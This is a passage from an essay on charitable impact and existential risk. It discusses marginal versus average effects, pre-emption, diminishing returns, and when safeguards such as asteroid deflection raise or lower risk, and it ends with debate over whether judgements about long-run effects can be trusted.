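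A buyer can still expect a single purchase to make no difference if a buffer absorbs small changes in sales completely and the buyer knows that sales are well within its limits. Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, as it has for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues accept that one sandwich probably has an unusually small effect here, though still a larger one than people might think. A customer could treat the effect as negligible only if they were more than 99% sure that sales would stay within an even narrower range.

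On chickens, the replies seem stronger than the objection. Most of Budolfson's reasons for expecting one signal to disappear would also lead us to expect large changes to disappear, but large changes don't disappear. In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* (2020), Norcross also rejects the criticisms. But these replies succeed because of evidence about the chicken market, so they offer little support to a donor who has no similar evidence about a cause.

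Chappell holds that the marginal effect is what matters, and that the group's average effect is often the best guide to it if we have no reason to think our position is unrepresentative. This rule is sensible, but donors often have such a reason, because they know they are giving after others who had the first choice of projects.

### Effects too small to notice

The reply about thresholds also requires some single contribution to matter. Nefsky doubts that one always does, and adapts a case of Parfit's in which 10,000 people each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Together the pints relieve great suffering, but each pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint more, and it seems nobody could feel the difference.

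Kagan concedes that if such cases existed, appealing to expected effects wouldn't help, because no contribution would have even a small chance of mattering, but he denies that they exist. Hedden defends this denial by arguing that "exactly as painful as" is a transitive relation. If the men's thirst were exactly as bad after each pint as before it, it would be exactly as bad after 10,000 pints as after none. So at least one pint must make a difference, even if the men can't tell which. Nefsky replies that this argument resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, and that pointing to a paradox everyone has to face isn't enough to refute a view. She thinks that people can help to prevent a harm even if their own contribution makes no difference to it.

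This dispute matters less for efforts to reduce a risk. A fall in the probability of a catastrophe counts even if nobody feels it, and a fall of one in a billion is worth something if billions of lives are at stake. A donor may have other reasons to join a common effort, such as fairness, but these reasons don't show that joining makes the outcome more likely.

### If someone else would have done the same

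A contribution can cross a threshold and still make no difference, because another would have crossed it soon afterwards. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses Budolfson's version of this argument. If one person's drive takes the world's emissions past a dangerous level, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later. Nefsky notes that if emissions one day peak exactly at a threshold and then fall, each drive will have made a difference, though she considers this very unlikely. This exception is much like Kagan's correction about the day's total, but covers decades instead of a day. The chance that the total ends exactly at a threshold is tiny, but the harm would be large, so the small chance doesn't by itself show that the expected harm is negligible.

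Sometimes one person's contribution doesn't have even a small chance of making a difference. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who disapproves of chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another chemist will certainly take the job and do equivalent work. George's work would have a large effect on the world, but the same amount of this work gets done whether or not he accepts. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption.

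Pre-emption is often partial. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms need permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the number of permits is limited. If one household uses less electricity, its supplier buys fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. But some emissions need no permit, so Venkatesh expects a household that cuts its emissions by a tonne to reduce the world's emissions, though by less than a tonne.

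Donors face the same problem when other funders like the same projects. Let r be the probability that someone else would have paid for a project, P the good that the project does, and Q the good that the other funder does with the money saved. Then

expected effect of the grant = (1 − r) × P + r × Q

Suppose a grant funds a project that lowers some risk by 4 units, but there is a 75% chance that another funder would have paid for it anyway. If that funder would otherwise spend the money on something that lowers the risk by 1 unit, the grant's expected reduction in risk is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 units, less than half of what the project achieves. If the funder would instead spend it on something that raises the risk by 2 units, the expected reduction is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 units, meaning the grant increases the risk even though the project lowers it.

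A grant can also attract other money. If one foundation's support persuades a second to contribute, the first may be responsible for more than its own share, provided the second would otherwise have spent its money less well.

### The next billion dollars

Earlier donors usually fund the best opportunities they can find, so later money tends to achieve less, which economists call diminishing returns. This makes the marginal effect of a donation smaller than the average effect, even if there are no thresholds and nobody else would have given in the donor's place.

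As an invented example, suppose that spending x billion dollars lowers the probability of some catastrophe by

0.10 × (1 − exp(−x/5))

Spending can remove at most 10 percentage points, and each billion removes less than the one before. The marginal effect is the slope of this curve, 0.02 × exp(−x/5) per billion.

| Spent so far | Total removed | Average per billion | Effect of further money, per billion |
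| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| $5 billion | 6.3 points | 1.3 points | 0.74 points |
| $10 billion | 8.6 points | 0.86 points | 0.27 points |
| $20 billion | 9.8 points | 0.49 points | 0.04 points |

After the first $10 billion has been spent, a donor who relied on the average return would overestimate the effect of a small grant by a factor of three. An extra $1 billion would remove about 0.25 points, slightly less than the table suggests, because returns keep falling as the donor spends it.

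Unlike in the chicken case, uncertainty about other people's contributions doesn't bring the marginal effect up to the average. If the donor thinks that total spending is equally likely to be $5 billion, $10 billion or $15 billion, the expected marginal effect is 0.37 points per billion, still less than half the average at $10 billion. This is because Isaacs and colleagues averaged over the *next* million purchases, which smooths out jumps near the current total but gives no reason to expect further contributions to do as much good as the first ones did.

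Averages can also lead a donor to the wrong cause. Another cause might, after $10 billion, have an average effect of 0.5 points per billion and a marginal effect of 0.4. New money would do more good there than in the cause in the table, even though the other cause's average is lower.

Some curves have a different shape. Ten monitoring stations might be useless until all ten are working, and then together reduce risk by 2 points. The average is 0.2 points per station, but a donor who pays for the tenth station reduces risk by the full 2 points, while one who pays for the fourth achieves nothing unless others pay for the rest. This example supports Chappell's warning against judging a whole series of contributions by its first step.

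An additional effort can do harm even when past efforts have helped on average. Suppose spending x billion dollars lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 2x − 0.12x² percentage points, perhaps because too many mediators with rival plans get in each other's way. Then $10 billion lowers it by 8 points, an average of 0.8 points per billion, but $11 billion lowers it by only about 7.5. After the first $10 billion, another billion spent the same way would make the catastrophe more likely.

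### Finding out which figure applies

A donor can't tell where on the curve a cause is now by dividing what it has achieved by what it has cost. The most direct evidence is how results changed when funding rose or fell by a modest amount, ideally for a reason unrelated to the level of danger, such as a large foundation changing its priorities. This is the equivalent of the figure of 76 chickens per 100. For a risk that nobody can observe directly, a donor would have to look at something easier to observe, such as which projects stopped when their funding did, and then judge how much those projects mattered.

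A foundation's list of applications gives similar evidence. If the best application it rejected is nearly as good as the typical one it accepted, returns are falling slowly. If the rejected ones are much worse, the average is a poor guide to what further grants would achieve. It also helps to know what an organisation is short of, since more money achieves little if there is nobody qualified to hire.

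Forecasters can also estimate the marginal effect, if asked. Williams and colleagues asked them what $500 million would do for the crisis communications network. Asking how valuable past spending on nuclear safety has been would have produced a different number, less useful to a donor.

When a project has a minimum cost, a donor needs to know how much others have pledged. If a simulation platform costs $3 million and firm pledges total $2.9 million, another $100,000 may determine whether it gets built. If pledges total only $200,000, the same donation will probably achieve nothing.

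A foundation can get evidence about replacement by looking up the projects it turned down in earlier years. If most of them found the money elsewhere and went ahead unchanged, most of the projects it funded would probably have gone ahead without its money too.

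## Why the base rate of a catastrophe matters to whether a safeguard helps

The same safeguard, working the same way, can lower the risk of a catastrophe in one place and raise it in another. This can happen when the safeguard has a small chance of causing the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and that catastrophe is much rarer in the second place.

Many safeguards carry some chance of causing a catastrophe. A warning system can give a false alarm that provokes an attack, and a laboratory working on a vaccine can let the virus escape. The astronomer Carl Sagan liked to tell the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. According to the magazine Skeptic, the marsh had been protecting the city from its enemies, who wiped out the people once it was drained.

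### Catastrophes prevented and catastrophes caused

Three numbers determine whether a safeguard of this kind helps:

- r is the chance of the catastrophe without the safeguard.
- e is the chance that the safeguard prevents a catastrophe that was coming.
- b is the chance that the safeguard causes a catastrophe when none was coming.

A catastrophe is coming with probability r, so the safeguard removes re from the risk. With probability 1 − r none is coming, so the safeguard adds (1 − r)b. Together,

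change in risk = (1 − r)b − re

The safeguard therefore lowers the risk only if re is greater than (1 − r)b, or

e/b > (1 − r)/r

The right-hand side is the odds against the catastrophe. If they are 99 to 1, the safeguard helps only if it is more than 99 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe when one is coming as to cause one when none is.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent e = 20% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and would cause a catastrophe in 0.3% of the cases where none would otherwise happen.

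| Risk without the safeguard | Prevented | Caused | Risk with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 points | 0.15 points | 40.15% |
| 10% | 2 points | 0.27 points | 8.27% |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.297 points | 1.097% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.2997 points | 0.38% |

The safeguard is equally effective in every row, but it lowers the risk in the upper two rows and raises it in the lower two. The break-even point is r = b/(b + e), about 1.5% here. In the bottom row the safeguard nearly quadruples the risk, because there is hardly anything for it to prevent and almost the same opportunity for it to do harm as in the other rows.

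Someone who judges a safeguard by e alone will miss this, and so will someone who compares e with b and concludes that a measure 67 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one must be worth having. Psychologists call this kind of mistake base-rate neglect. A better-known example is a patient who tests positive for a very rare disease and assumes that they probably have it, although even a good test can give mostly false positives when a disease is rare.

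A good record from a field where the harm is common can mislead in the same way. A perfect trial in such a field might find that a safeguard cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 50% to 40.15%. Since a trial doesn't reveal how many cases the safeguard harmed, this result fits the safeguard in the table, but also one with e = 19.7% that never backfires and one with e = 30% and b = 10.3%. Where the risk is 1%, the one that never backfires would lower it to about 0.8%, the one in the table would raise it to about 1.1%, and the one with b = 10.3% would raise it to about 10.9%.

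The same side effects matter much less when the catastrophe is likely. If r is 50%, a safeguard helps whenever e is greater than b, and if r is 90%, it can help even when b is several times as large as e. Surgeons reason this way when they offer a dying patient an operation they couldn't justify performing on a healthy one. People who agree about how a safeguard works can therefore disagree about whether to adopt it, only because they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is.

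The formula assumes that the catastrophes caused are as bad as the ones prevented. If those caused are only half as bad, they should count for half as much. The formula also holds e and b fixed as r changes, which is unrealistic for a warning system whose operators become more nervous in a crisis.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Sagan and his fellow astronomer Steven Ostro thought that asteroid deflection, a proposed safeguard for humanity, might fail this test. Since the 1960s people had suggested exploding nuclear weapons near an asteroid heading for Earth to push it off course. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it.

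By one estimate, an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, and a global catastrophe of this kind happens about once every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Even a deflection system that never failed would therefore lower the risk only if its own chance of causing an impact was below about 1 in 5,000 per century. If it failed half the time, the limit would be 1 in 10,000.

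Sagan and Ostro had no estimate of b, but they thought the annual probability of misuse was "probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. They pointed out that people like Hitler and Stalin sometimes come to power, and that incompetent technicians could also cause a disaster. They didn't think aiming an asteroid at the Earth would be orders of magnitude harder than deflecting one. Of the 100 or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to divert it into the Earth. But astronomers believed there were about 2,000, and if they found nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to pick a suitable one and divert it.

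Even so, Sagan and Ostro supported a survey to find them, which would cost about $300 million, and advised against building the means of deflection until the survey found a threatening object. The formula shows why the order matters. If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course, r for that asteroid is close to 1, and almost any mission that might deflect it is worth the side effects. If they find that no asteroid is coming, r is close to 0 and a deflection system could only do harm. Waiting for the survey lets us build the system only if it would help, and the wait adds little risk because the survey would probably give decades of warning.

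Comets from the outer solar system are an exception because they may give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious danger. But they also thought an adequate defence against long-period comets was unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks.

In *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects* (2020), Morbidelli, Delbo and colleagues estimated that there are about 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, and that one hits the Earth every 750,000 years on average. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) lowers the number to about 830. According to Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth*, astronomers have catalogued about 95% of them and found none that threatens the Earth for at least 1,000 years. If the remaining 5% account for 5% of the earlier impact rate, the chance that one of them will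 hit in the next century is about 1 in 150,000. Keeping a perfect deflection system ready for that century would then reduce the risk only if the system had less than a 1 in 150,000 chance of causing a comparable impact itself. By making the base rate much lower, the survey has made it harder to justify building such a system in advance.

The case for deflection is stronger for smaller asteroids. Sagan and Ostro thought that an asteroid about 200 metres across, which might affect the global climate, hits about every 10,000 years. That makes r about 1% a century, so a system that stopped every natural impact of this kind would lower the expected number of impacts even if it had a 0.9% chance per century of causing one. But if the same system could also divert a much larger asteroid towards Earth, it could cause far more harm than it was built to prevent.

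### Replies to Sagan and Ostro

Most replies argue that b is very small. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* points out that a defender only has to make an asteroid miss, while an attacker has to hit a small target, so a country might be able to deflect asteroids but not aim them. Asteroids would also be poor weapons. They are hard to hide and take months or more to arrive, the victim might be able to deflect them again, and a large one would harm the attacker too. A commenter in the discussion *Risks from asteroids* adds that if natural impacts are so rare, few asteroids can come close enough to use.

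Founders Pledge also argues that anyone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have cheaper ways to do it, such as biological weapons. This is probably its strongest argument, because b should count only catastrophes that would not have happened otherwise. If someone able to divert an asteroid would have released an engineered virus instead, the ability to deflect asteroids hasn't added much to the danger.

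These replies make misuse seem unlikely, but under the formula, it must be extremely unlikely for the safeguard to help. Someone could reasonably call a one in a thousand chance of misuse in the next century low, but it would still be five times the natural risk that Sagan and Ostro started from. Founders Pledge thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely but doesn't give a probability, and it allows that they could become more attractive if people settle other parts of the solar system.

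Another way to reduce b is to choose a safer method. An article in Scientific American argues that a spacecraft could deflect the vast majority of objects by crashing into them, and that a second spacecraft could use its gravity to correct an object's path if necessary. NASA tested the crash method successfully in 2022. This method avoids the need for nuclear weapons in space, although Sagan and Ostro thought their argument applied to non-nuclear methods too.

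Using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids could also affect the risk of nuclear war and other violent conflict. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, weighs this effect against the collisions the explosives might prevent. He finds that they may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions, and that it isn't clear whether a policy of using them would make conflict more or less likely. He reaches no firm conclusion about the overall risk, but thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase it.

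### What 80 years without nuclear war can tell us

Astronomers can estimate r well for asteroids because they can count the objects that might hit us, but there is nothing similar to count for nuclear war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* asks how anyone could know how likely nuclear war is, or how far national policies change that likelihood "for better or worse".

The obvious evidence is that no nuclear war happened in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of 80 years without one is (1 − annual risk)^80.

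| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

This record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%, but it hardly helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Someone who first thought those two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. For the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1, the peace would have to last about 330 years.

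The difference between 0.1% and 1% a year can determine whether a safeguard helps. Over ten years, the risks are about 1% and 10%. If the values of e and b in the first table applied to a decade, that safeguard would raise the risk of war in the first case and lower it in the second. We can't tell from eighty years of peace which case we are in. We can sometimes still decide, because the change in risk is linear in r, so people who are unsure of r can use their average estimate. With odds of two to one in favour of the lower risk, the average is nearly 4% a decade, which is above the break-even point of 1.5%. But that average comes mostly from the possibility that the risk is 1% a year, which the record neither confirms nor rules out. The average also depends on having started with even odds.

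We can learn even less from the record about whether any particular effort helped. Suppose the risk has been 1% a year. Arms control may have halved it from 2%, had no effect, or doubled it from 0.5%. The chance of 80 peaceful years is 45% in all three cases, because it depends only on the actual risk, not on what the risk would have been without arms control. Anyone who credits the peace to arms control, or to a large arsenal, therefore needs other evidence.

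### Why nobody finds an extinction in their own past

The base rate is harder to estimate when the catastrophe is human extinction. People can look back and find wars, plagues and eruptions, but they can never find that their own species died out. The fact that humans have survived so far might therefore be no evidence of how likely extinction is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that we underestimate the chance of natural disasters that could have killed us, because we can only look back on a past that we survived. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on only 50 of the 500 that do. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The real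 chance was 1 in 2, so the frequency observers find is too low by a factor of 5.5.

The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have wiped us out. They thought the problem affected estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares when those estimates rely mainly on Earth's record. It does not affect telescope counts of asteroids, because telescopes can observe asteroids that haven't hit us.

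### A limit on natural risks

Humanity's long survival still looks like evidence of something. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set a limit on all natural risks combined, including ones nobody has thought of. If the chance of extinction each year is a small constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

exp(−μt)

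*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

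They then checked whether this was an illusion of the kind Ćirković and colleagues described. Such an illusion could arise if a species needs a long time to develop science, because any species able to ask the question would already have survived that long. They found that this changed the limits surprisingly little. If the danger were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, before something killed them, so their histories would be much shorter than ours. In a model where science arrives by a single chance step, the limits never more than doubled, however slow the step was. The argument fails if science takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, but they found this implausible, since nearly all biological and cultural change involves some luck.

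Extinctions of other species provide a check that doesn't depend on our own survival. Over 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limits on the natural rate of human extinction were consistent with the rates at which mammal species die out.

The likely upper limit on the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century. To lower the overall risk, a safeguard that would prevent a fifth of natural extinctions must therefore probably have less than a 1 in 4,300 chance of causing one in a century. But the limit applies only to dangers our ancestors also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for nuclear or biological warfare or for climate change caused by people. Applying the same method to 80 years without nuclear war gives a likely upper limit of about 3% a year, which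 is too high to be reassuring.

### Does survival count as evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no illusion to correct. He accepts that observers on dangerous planets will find fewer disasters in their past than they should expect from the true rate. But observers don't know the true rate, and are trying to estimate it from the number of disasters they have found.

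An invented example with two groups of a million planets shows why the direction matters. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on the dangerous planets and 1 in 11 on the safer ones. As before, life survives an eruption one time in ten. After 11 periods, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
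| Still have life | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still have life and had exactly one eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Suppose we look back and find one eruption in 11 periods. With this history, we are probably on a safer planet, where the true rate is the same as the rate we observed. Among planets that still have life, 39% of the dangerous ones have this history, compared with 10% of the safer ones, but so few dangerous planets still have life that more than 98% of all planets with this history are safer ones.

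Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. Long survival is evidence that the rate of disasters is low, but the number of past disasters, taken together with survival, is evidence that the rate is higher than it looks. He argues that these two pieces of evidence cancel out. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal is evidence of how deadly eruptions are, but no further evidence of how often they happen.

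Thomas makes the same point with an observer on Mars, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, so nobody would doubt that its survival is evidence for her. Since we know the same things about the Earth's history as she does, he sees no reason for us to draw a different conclusion just because we couldn't have had other evidence.

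Thomas concedes that this depends on disputed questions about how to reason when the number of observers is a matter of chance. Someone who thinks we should take our existence for granted before looking at the evidence will still compare the percentages among survivors. Thomas's argument seems more convincing, since it is hard to see why we should ignore something we know just because we could not have learned the opposite. The dispute also matters less for natural risks, because both sides support a low limit on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues usually found the correction to be small, and Thomas thinks there should be none.

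### The record of failed predictions of doom

In October 1844, thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return and the world to end. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't ended. Sceptics often conclude from this that present warnings about human extinction are wrong too.

Nobody could have found a correct prediction of extinction in the record, since nobody would have survived to confirm it. On Thomas's view the record of failed predictions is still evidence, but its strength depends on what the predictions claimed. Suppose there have been 100 independent predictions. If each had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all of them would fail is about 1 in 38,000. If each had a 1% chance, it is 37%. The record is therefore strong evidence against prophets who were sure that the end was near, but weak evidence against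 a warning of a 1% chance of extinction, which would still be alarming. In practice the predictions were also not independent, since a single comet could inspire many pamphlets.

Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test of whether warnings deserve attention, because people survive to see which ones come true. Before 2020, many specialists correctly warned of a serious pandemic. Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase out the gases.

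The predictions also rest on different grounds. Miller worked out his date from the Bible, so his failure gives us little reason to doubt a calculation of an asteroid's orbit, just as the failures of bloodletting give us little reason to doubt antibiotics.

A risk can be real even if a class of predictions about it is worthless. If a smoke alarm goes off at random, the sound isn't evidence of a fire, but a fire is still possible, so the owner still has reason to keep fire insurance. Someone who ignores the alarm should return to their earlier estimate of the risk. We have a reasonably good estimate for asteroids. But for dangers that people have only recently created, a short record without a catastrophe is consistent with a wide range of possible rates.

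Overestimating or underestimating the risk of a catastrophe can lead someone to make the wrong choice about a safeguard. Someone who trusts an exaggerated warning and puts the risk at 10% when it is really 1% will adopt the safeguard in the first table and make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who has heard too many false alarms and puts the risk at 1% when it is really 10% will reject the same safeguard, which would have removed about a sixth of the risk.

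## Whether efforts against existential risk can be trusted to lower it

Whether a safeguard lowers a risk depends on how often it prevents a catastrophe and how often it causes one. Nobody has measured either for most work against existential risk. People who lobby for treaties or study AI safety mostly rely on reasoning to judge whether their work raises or lowers the risk, and DiGiovanni has argued that we can't trust this kind of reasoning.

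We usually achieve everyday aims because we understand the mechanisms involved and have succeeded in similar situations before. DiGiovanni thinks that people who work on existential risk have neither advantage. We know little, for example, about how AI systems much more capable than people would behave. A short timescale does not help if it contains a lot of unfamiliar change. If AI developed very fast, someone trying to steer the next ten years might be as badly placed as someone in 1900 trying to steer events a century away.

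Campaigners also get no feedback on whether their work makes extinction less likely. They can see whether a law passed, so after a few campaigns they may become good at getting laws passed without ever learning whether those laws raise or lower the risk.

DiGiovanni argues more broadly that we can't compare actions by all their consequences, which include how good the future would be if humanity survived. Someone could accept that and still believe that a particular treaty makes extinction less likely. But most of DiGiovanni's reasons, if they are good, also cast doubt on beliefs about extinction.

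### Discoveries that reversed the sign

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the very long-term future. They would probably have overlooked the value of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. DiGiovanni sees this as part of a pattern in which people keep finding considerations that change whether an action seems helpful or harmful, so there are probably more to find.

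One of his modern examples concerns factory farming. Telling people how intelligent farm animals are could make more animals suffer, even though it seems a good way to reduce suffering. People might switch from pork to chicken, and it takes many chickens to replace the meat of one pig.

Learning that a project does less good than expected can also show that joining it raises the risk. Suppose one more person on project A lowers a risk by 5 units, one more on project B lowers it by 4, and everyone who joins A draws somebody else away from B. Joining A then lowers the risk by 1 unit. If one more person on A turns out to lower the risk by only 3 units, joining A raises it by 1, even though the work on A still helps.

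A history of reversals doesn't by itself leave us with no idea of the direction, though. Suppose there are n important considerations that we haven't found, and each independently has a probability f of reversing the sign. If our judgement is right about everything we know so far, it is right overall when the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

(1 + (1 − 2f)^n) / 2

If f is 30%, this is 70% with one undiscovered consideration, 58% with two and 53% with three. It approaches 50% as more are added, but stays above it as long as f is less than 50%.

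DiGiovanni could reply that f may well be half. Some considerations are important enough to settle the sign whatever we thought before, and a single undiscovered one would bring the probability down to exactly 50%. He thinks we have already found several, such as the number of wild animals or of people not yet born. But these matter more to how good the future will be than to whether humanity survives.

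We can't estimate f from his examples, because he chose them for being reversals. A fair estimate would need a list of all the considerations people have discovered about some set of projects, including the many that changed nothing. Even a judgement with a 53% chance of being right about the direction may be bad to act on, if the harm when it is wrong is larger than the benefit when it is right.

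### Do snap judgements beat chance?

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that our guesses about long-run effects are probably better than nothing, because guesses about world politics are. In December 2017 a forecasting website asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and did no research, but he gave a probability of 10% the day after the question opened. None of them scheduled a referendum.

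The website grades forecasts by their Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the sum of the squared errors on the two answers. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.5. Lewis's forecast scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Across all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. He thinks judging long-run effects calls for the same kind of reasoning as political forecasting. In both, people have to weigh several uncertain chains of inference against each other and may have missed something important, yet their overall guesses about politics still beat chance.

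But beating 0.5 may take less insight than it seems. Forecasting websites often ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. If such events happened one time in ten, someone who knew nothing about politics and always answered 10% would score 0.18, which is better than Lewis's average.

Lewis says that his own 10% came mostly from a base rate of this kind. He replies that base rates are often not enough in politics either. For example, a forecaster in early 2019 who wanted to predict whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could easily have looked up how quickly people in such posts usually leave, but not how much weight to give a rumour that Mulvaney's position was shaky.

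Political forecasters can start from a base rate, but nobody knows the equivalent for existential risk, which is how often efforts of a certain kind lower it. Judging effects is also harder to practise than predicting events, because forecasters find out whether an event happened but never what would have happened without a particular grant. The effects are tiny as well. We would need roughly nine million similar cases to tell, by counting outcomes, whether a grant had lowered a 10% risk to 9.99% or raised it to 10.01%.

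DiGiovanni (2025, *Should you go with your best guess?*) thinks the record of political forecasts doesn't settle how precise our beliefs should be, especially in unfamiliar fields. He has also pointed out that superforecasters' probabilities for disasters caused by AI differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

Lewis's argument has some force, because it would be odd if people's ability to weigh vague considerations vanished completely when nobody could check the results. But it supports only a little confidence, and more about questions that resemble ordinary politics, such as whether a treaty would calm a crisis, than about AI systems that nobody has built.

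### Acting without full understanding

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that we face the same difficulties in much simpler problems. Nobody has a complete model of their own life, and people have always had to make big decisions in unprecedented circumstances, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. They manage with instincts and rules of thumb, such as being honest, which work even for people who don't know why.

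DiGiovanni replies that these instincts work because evolution and experience favoured those that kept people alive and helped small groups to cooperate, but that nothing has trained us to prevent extinction. He also isn't sure that the emigrants had good reason for their choice if they were trying to benefit their distant descendants as well as themselves.

DiGiovanni offers a test for when our understanding is too coarse to compare two actions. We fill in the missing details in several ways, none more reasonable than the others, and see whether the comparison changes. Eating a sandwich comes out safe however we fill in the details, so we can eat it. The test is useful because different efforts against existential risk could get different results, although he expects nearly all of them to fail the test.

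Ngo also thinks that people who work on AI safety can learn from their mistakes. He thinks some of their efforts have backfired and others have succeeded. Efforts with visible results, such as attempts to persuade legislators, are easier to learn from than efforts whose effect on the risk is still disputed.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes hard questions from questions on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. It treats cluelessness as the extremely strong sceptical claim that a question is of the second kind. DiGiovanni's position is a little weaker, since he has conceded that we could plausibly compare some actions if we had a lot more evidence and better models.

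### Four good scenarios out of five

DiGiovanni's main reply to Lewis is that we may not know whether our intuitions point towards the truth or away from it overall. They may also depend on things other than the truth, such as which possibilities happen to occur to us, and he sees no way to tell what the net effect is. This would be a worse problem than weakness, because a weak signal would still be useful if we knew that it pointed towards the truth.

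A thought experiment by the blogger titotal makes this easier to test. It comes from an essay for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a week of responses to DiGiovanni on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in doing good effectively. Doug has never seen a fish until someone shows him a tank with four green fish and one red one. A friend then asks him whether the oceans contain more green fish than red. The tank hardly helps him answer, because he doesn't know how its owner chose the fish.

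Dave, who wants to found an AI company that takes safety seriously, is in the same position. A think tank describes five equally likely scenarios to him, and in four of them his company makes the future better. As with the fish in the tank, these scenarios don't give Dave an 80% chance of doing good unless the think tank somehow drew them at random from everything that could happen.

According to titotal, there would be a 97% chance that green fish outnumber red ones if the fish were a random sample. That is too high. If every share f of green fish in the oceans, from 0 to 1, was equally likely beforehand, the probability is about 89%, because the chance of drawing four green fish and one red is proportional to f⁴(1 − f), and 57/64 of the area under this curve lies above f = ½. The answer would be 97% for four green fish and no red one. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

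We can also calculate what happens when the sample is biased. Suppose that people are k times as likely to think of any given scenario in which their plan helps as of one in which it does harm. If f is now the true share of helpful scenarios, each one they think of is helpful with probability kf/(kf + 1 − f). Starting again from every share being equally likely, four helpful scenarios out of five give these results:

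| How much easier it is to think of helpful scenarios (k) | Probability that most scenarios are helpful |
| --- | --- |
| Equally easy | 89% |
| 2 times | 74% |
| 4 times | 54% |
| 10 times | 33% |

In the bottom row, the think tank's findings are evidence against the plan. If people find it ten times easier to think of good scenarios and still come up with a bad one, they should suspect there are many more bad ones.

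So DiGiovanni is right that the direction of the evidence, as well as its strength, can be unclear. k is also probably above 1. People think of a plan because of its benefits, while backfires often come from other people's reactions, which are harder to imagine.

A contributor to the discussion *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* is more optimistic. They suggest that undiscovered considerations tend to support the same conclusions as known ones, if only weakly, and that we should expect this unless we have a specific reason to think our knowledge misleads us. They add that researchers might one day test this hypothesis by having AI systems predict outcomes in complicated simulated worlds.

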